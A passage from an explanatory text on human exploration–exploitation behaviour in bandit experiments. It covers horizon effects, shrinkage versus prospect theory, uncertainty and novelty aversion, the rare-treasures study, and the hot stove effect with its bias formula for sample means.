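Later studies have found the same effect of the horizon, but its size varies. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports a clear effect among 46 people. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* (Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports a weak one among 82 people, who chose the less familiar machine 51% of the time with one free choice and 55% with six, a difference that could be due to chance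 (p = 0.084). In related games, *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth* reports a small effect and *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* reports a large one.

The theory also predicts that impatient people will explore less, because they care less about the later payoffs that information would improve. Sadeghiyeh and colleagues tested this by measuring impatience with choices between amounts such as $11 today and $30 in a week. Impatient people did change their behaviour less between the two horizons, but mainly because they chose the unfamiliar machine more often when they had only one choice, which the theory doesn't predict.

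### Gains, losses and prior beliefs

Someone may pick the unfamiliar machine because they like uncertainty or because they want to learn about it. Liking uncertainty would affect a single choice as much as the first of six, but wanting to learn should matter only when more choices follow. Krueger, Wilson and Cohen (2017) used this difference to separate the two motives in *Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses*. They ran the horizon task with 39 people and analysed data from the 34 who performed better than chance. The machines added points in half of the games and took points away in the other half.

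A longer horizon made people choose the unfamiliar machine more often (p = 0.004), by about as much in games with losses as in games with gains. People also chose it more often in games with losses, whatever the horizon, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.046 in a one-sided test).

The usual explanation for such a difference is prospect theory, in which people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. Krueger and colleagues proposed shrinkage instead. Suppose a player expects machines to give about 0 points, with a standard deviation of 40. A machine that has given 60 points once then has a posterior mean of 57.7, while one that has averaged 60 over three trials has a posterior mean of 59.2, so the player should prefer the familiar machine by 1.5 points. If both machines have instead taken away an average of 60 points per trial, the posterior means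 are −57.7 and −59.2, and the unfamiliar machine is better by 1.5.

Prospect theory implies that people will choose the uncertain option more often when both machines pay more, whereas shrinkage implies that they will choose it less often. In the example, shrinkage produces a penalty for the unfamiliar machine of 1.5 points at an average of 60 and 1.0 at an average of 40. The results favoured shrinkage, clearly for losses and less clearly for gains, where a simple comparison gave p = 0.072.

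People in this experiment therefore seem to have corrected for noise roughly as the optimizer's curse requires, and to have added a bonus when they had more choices ahead. But their prior was wrong for the game. The machines' averages were centred on 50 points for gains and −50 for losses, so a well-informed player would have shrunk estimates towards those values and, with one choice left, would have had no overall preference for either kind of machine.

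### Avoiding the unknown

Later work suggests that many people start with a dislike of unfamiliar options, which a long horizon only weakens. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks*, gave 236 people three bandit tasks and tested 175 of them again six weeks later. The effect of the horizon appeared in both sessions. But in the long games, people only slightly preferred the unfamiliar machine in the first session and showed no detectable preference for it in the second. Most of the effect came from people avoiding that machine when they had only one choice to make.

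The same people also avoided uncertainty in a game with four machines whose average payoffs drifted over 200 rounds. Simulations showed that they would have earned considerably more by seeking out uncertain machines. In the horizon task, by contrast, exploring made no difference to earnings. Four forced trials usually revealed which machine was better, and in the games that Witte and colleagues used, one more trial of the unfamiliar machine never changed which one looked better. With the payoffs from an earlier study, it would have improved people's judgement in only 9% of games. The task can therefore show whether people respond to the horizon, but those who don't lose little money. Witte and colleagues' version also required players to remember past payoffs, which Wilson's version displayed on the screen.

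Avoiding uncertainty can also be worthwhile. Elise Payzan-LeNestour and Peter Bossaerts studied a game with six options, three red and three blue. Choosing an option could win the player money, lose them money or do neither. From time to time, all the options of one colour changed without warning, so that good ones became bad and bad ones good. In 2011, they found that the model that best described people's choices subtracted a penalty for uncertainty.

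Their 2012 analysis of 62 players added a second motive. When a player's current option suddenly changed, the others of the same colour had probably changed too, and players became keener to try them. A model with both this motive and the penalty for uncertainty described 82% of players better than a model with the new motive alone. In 500 simulated games, a model with the penalty earned more than one with a bonus for uncertainty, and the combined model earned the most. Avoiding uncertain options therefore helped in this game, although a similar habit did harm in Witte's, where conditions also changed.

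Experimental results may conflict partly because researchers treat "new" and "uncertain" as the same thing. Cockburn, Man and colleagues (2021) separated the two in *Novelty and uncertainty interact to regulate the balance between exploration and exploitation*, using a series of imaginary casinos. Each casino had some slot machines that players recognised from earlier casinos and some they had never seen. Every casino reset the chances of winning, so a machine could look familiar while its value was unknown.

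Among 32 players, willingness to try uncertain machines fell as the end of a visit approached, as the theory predicts. But the appeal of new-looking machines grew, even though players had less and less time to use what they learned from trying one. A second group of 79 also preferred novelty and avoided uncertainty. Cockburn and colleagues explain the appeal of novelty as an inflated first estimate of what a new machine will pay. Someone with such an estimate would choose a new option even in a final choice, where an exploration bonus should be zero.

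In all these games, trying an unfamiliar option might mean giving up some immediate reward. Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy removed this trade-off in *Human Exploration Strategically Balances Approaching and Avoiding Uncertainty*. Their 194 participants explored four tables, each with two decks of cards, to learn which deck on each table had more cards of a given colour. On each turn, they chose between two of the tables and turned over one card. They earned nothing while exploring and 25 cents for each correct answer in a later test.

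People usually chose the table they were less sure about. But when they knew very little about both tables, roughly when they were less than two-thirds sure of the answer for each, they tended to choose the one they were more sure about. They decided more quickly when they avoided uncertainty, and those who avoided it most did no worse in the test. Abir and colleagues conclude that sticking with a better-known table saves mental effort when a choice is hard. The comparison between people is only a correlation, but it suggests that people can learn more slowly and still learn as much in the end.

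Economists often explain a reluctance to experiment by ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing how good an option is on average. Anderson (2012) showed that ambiguity-averse people have lower Gittins indices than is optimal, so they seem to undervalue information. For example, the untried option from the earlier calculations had an index of 0.62 with a uniform prior and a discount factor of 0.75. Suppose someone also considers a more pessimistic prior, equivalent to having seen one failure, and judges the option by whichever prior is worse. Their index is only 0.43, so they will choose a guaranteed payoff of 0.5 instead.

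Anderson found that people who dislike ambiguity should be willing to pay more than others to learn an option's true average, since that would remove the ambiguity. Someone who refuses to try an unfamiliar restaurant may therefore still be eager to read its reviews.

### Rare treasures and rare disasters

The same person can also explore too much in one setting and too little in another. In *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives*, Teodorescu and Erev (2013) showed 20 students a grid of 144 unmarked keys and let them press one key per round for 100 rounds. A key paid something only the first time a student pressed it, and 0 after that. Each student played two versions without being told the odds.

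| Version | Usual result of a new key (90%) | Rare result (10%) | Average | New keys in the last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare treasures | lose 1 | win 10 | +0.1 | 31% |
| Rare disasters | win 1 | lose 10 | −0.1 | 69% |

The best strategy was to press a new key every time in the first version and never in the second, but 15 of the 20 students explored more in the second. Random mistakes can't explain this, because they would pull both exploration rates towards the middle without reversing their order. Bad luck can't explain it either, because the new keys that students had tried before the last 20 rounds had on average made money in the first version and lost money in the second.

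Teodorescu and Erev's explanation is that people rely on a handful of past experiences. Suppose a student recalls four earlier tries of new keys and explores if they add up to a gain. There is a 66% chance that none of the four produced the rare result, so the student would explore 34% of the time in the version with treasures and 66% in the version with disasters. These figures are close to the observed rates.

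No key could pay twice, so the students could never return to a good discovery. The chance to return is the main source of an exploration bonus in a bandit problem. The experiment measures how people judge new options as a class, which matters outside the laboratory because the value of exploring often comes from rare successes. If nine new restaurants in ten disappoint and the tenth becomes a favourite for years, someone who remembers only the last few meals will usually conclude that trying new places is a waste of money.

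### The hot stove effect

People can keep exploring too little even if they have no dislike of uncertainty and remember everything. If they avoid whatever went badly, they may never return to a good option after an unlucky start, like the greedy chooser described earlier. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and never again sat on one, even a cold one. They offer it as another explanation for risk aversion and resistance to change, which they note are usually attributed to a person's character or an organisation's culture.

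Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to people who choose an option less often after bad results but don't give it up completely.

To see the effect on recorded averages, suppose two options each succeed half the time. Someone tries each once, then makes a third trial with whichever did better, taking option 1 if they tie. The four possible pairs of first results are equally likely. The table shows each option's expected recorded average after the third trial, and the expected value of the higher average.

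| First results | Third trial | Option 1 | Option 2 | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | Option 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Only option 1 succeeds | Option 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Only option 2 succeeds | Option 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Neither succeeds | Option 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

Each option's recorded average is too low in expectation, at 0.44 instead of 0.5. But the higher of the two averages is too high in expectation, at 0.69, because of the optimizer's curse. If the third trial had always gone to option 1, each option's average would have been correct in expectation, and the higher one would have averaged 0.75. Favouring the better-looking option therefore reduces the overestimate in the higher average by a quarter in this example.

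The general formula, which *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* proves, is short. Let $N$ be the number of times someone tries an option, $\bar x$ the recorded average and $\mu$ the true one. The total payoff from the option is $N\bar x$, and its expected value is $\mu\,\mathbb{E}[N]$, even if earlier results influence $N$. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar x] - \mu = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\bar x, N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}.$$

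The average is too low whenever good results go together with more trials. For option 1 in the example, the covariance is 0.109 and the expected number of trials is 1.75, which gives a bias of −0.0625. The formula applies only to an option the analyst names in advance. The paper criticises *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* as misleading for practitioners because they often care most about the option that performed best, while its theorem also covers only an option and a stopping time fixed in advance.

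Optimism weakens the hot stove effect. In simulations reported in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, three options had true averages of 2, 1.5 and 1. Under an upper confidence bound rule, which is optimistic, the bias in the best option's estimated average soon disappeared. Under the greedy rule, it levelled off below zero, because in some runs the rule permanently stopped choosing the best option. Estimates for the inferior options could stay too low for a long time under both rules, though by a smaller amount under the optimistic rule.

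### Is caution a mistake?

The hot stove effect makes it hard to judge people's caution from their habits. Suppose a survey finds that most people who once tried a certain cuisine now avoid it and rate it poorly. They may dislike uncertainty, or they may have sensibly stopped after a bad first meal. Even someone who follows the Gittins index gives up on some good options permanently, as in the earlier example with a guaranteed 0.6. We would therefore expect many people to have abandoned a good option even if everyone explored optimally.

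Experiments with forced trials avoid this problem because everyone starts with a controlled amount of evidence. But players also bring beliefs from outside the game, which these experiments don't control. Krueger's players seem to have expected too little from machines that added points. That expectation was wrong in the game, but it may be reasonable in daily life, where nobody has selected most unfamiliar things to be as good as the familiar alternative. We would need to know how often unfamiliar options turn out well outside the laboratory before calling such a prior irrational.

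The stakes in these games were also small, and no choice could cause an irreversible loss. A general habit of avoiding the unknown might cost a few dollars in an experiment but prevent a disaster elsewhere. The experiments neither show nor rule out this benefit.

Researchers also can't reliably identify cautious people with these games. In Witte's study, a person's tendency to seek information in the horizon task was only weakly related to the same measure six weeks later (a reliability of 0.30, where 1 would be perfect). Its correlations with the same tendency in the other two tasks were even weaker, at 0.12 and 0.17. Combining the tasks gave better measures, but these still had no significant correlation with how curious or open to experience people said they were. Researchers therefore can't yet use the games to find out whether people who avoid unfamiliar options do worse in life than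 those who try them.
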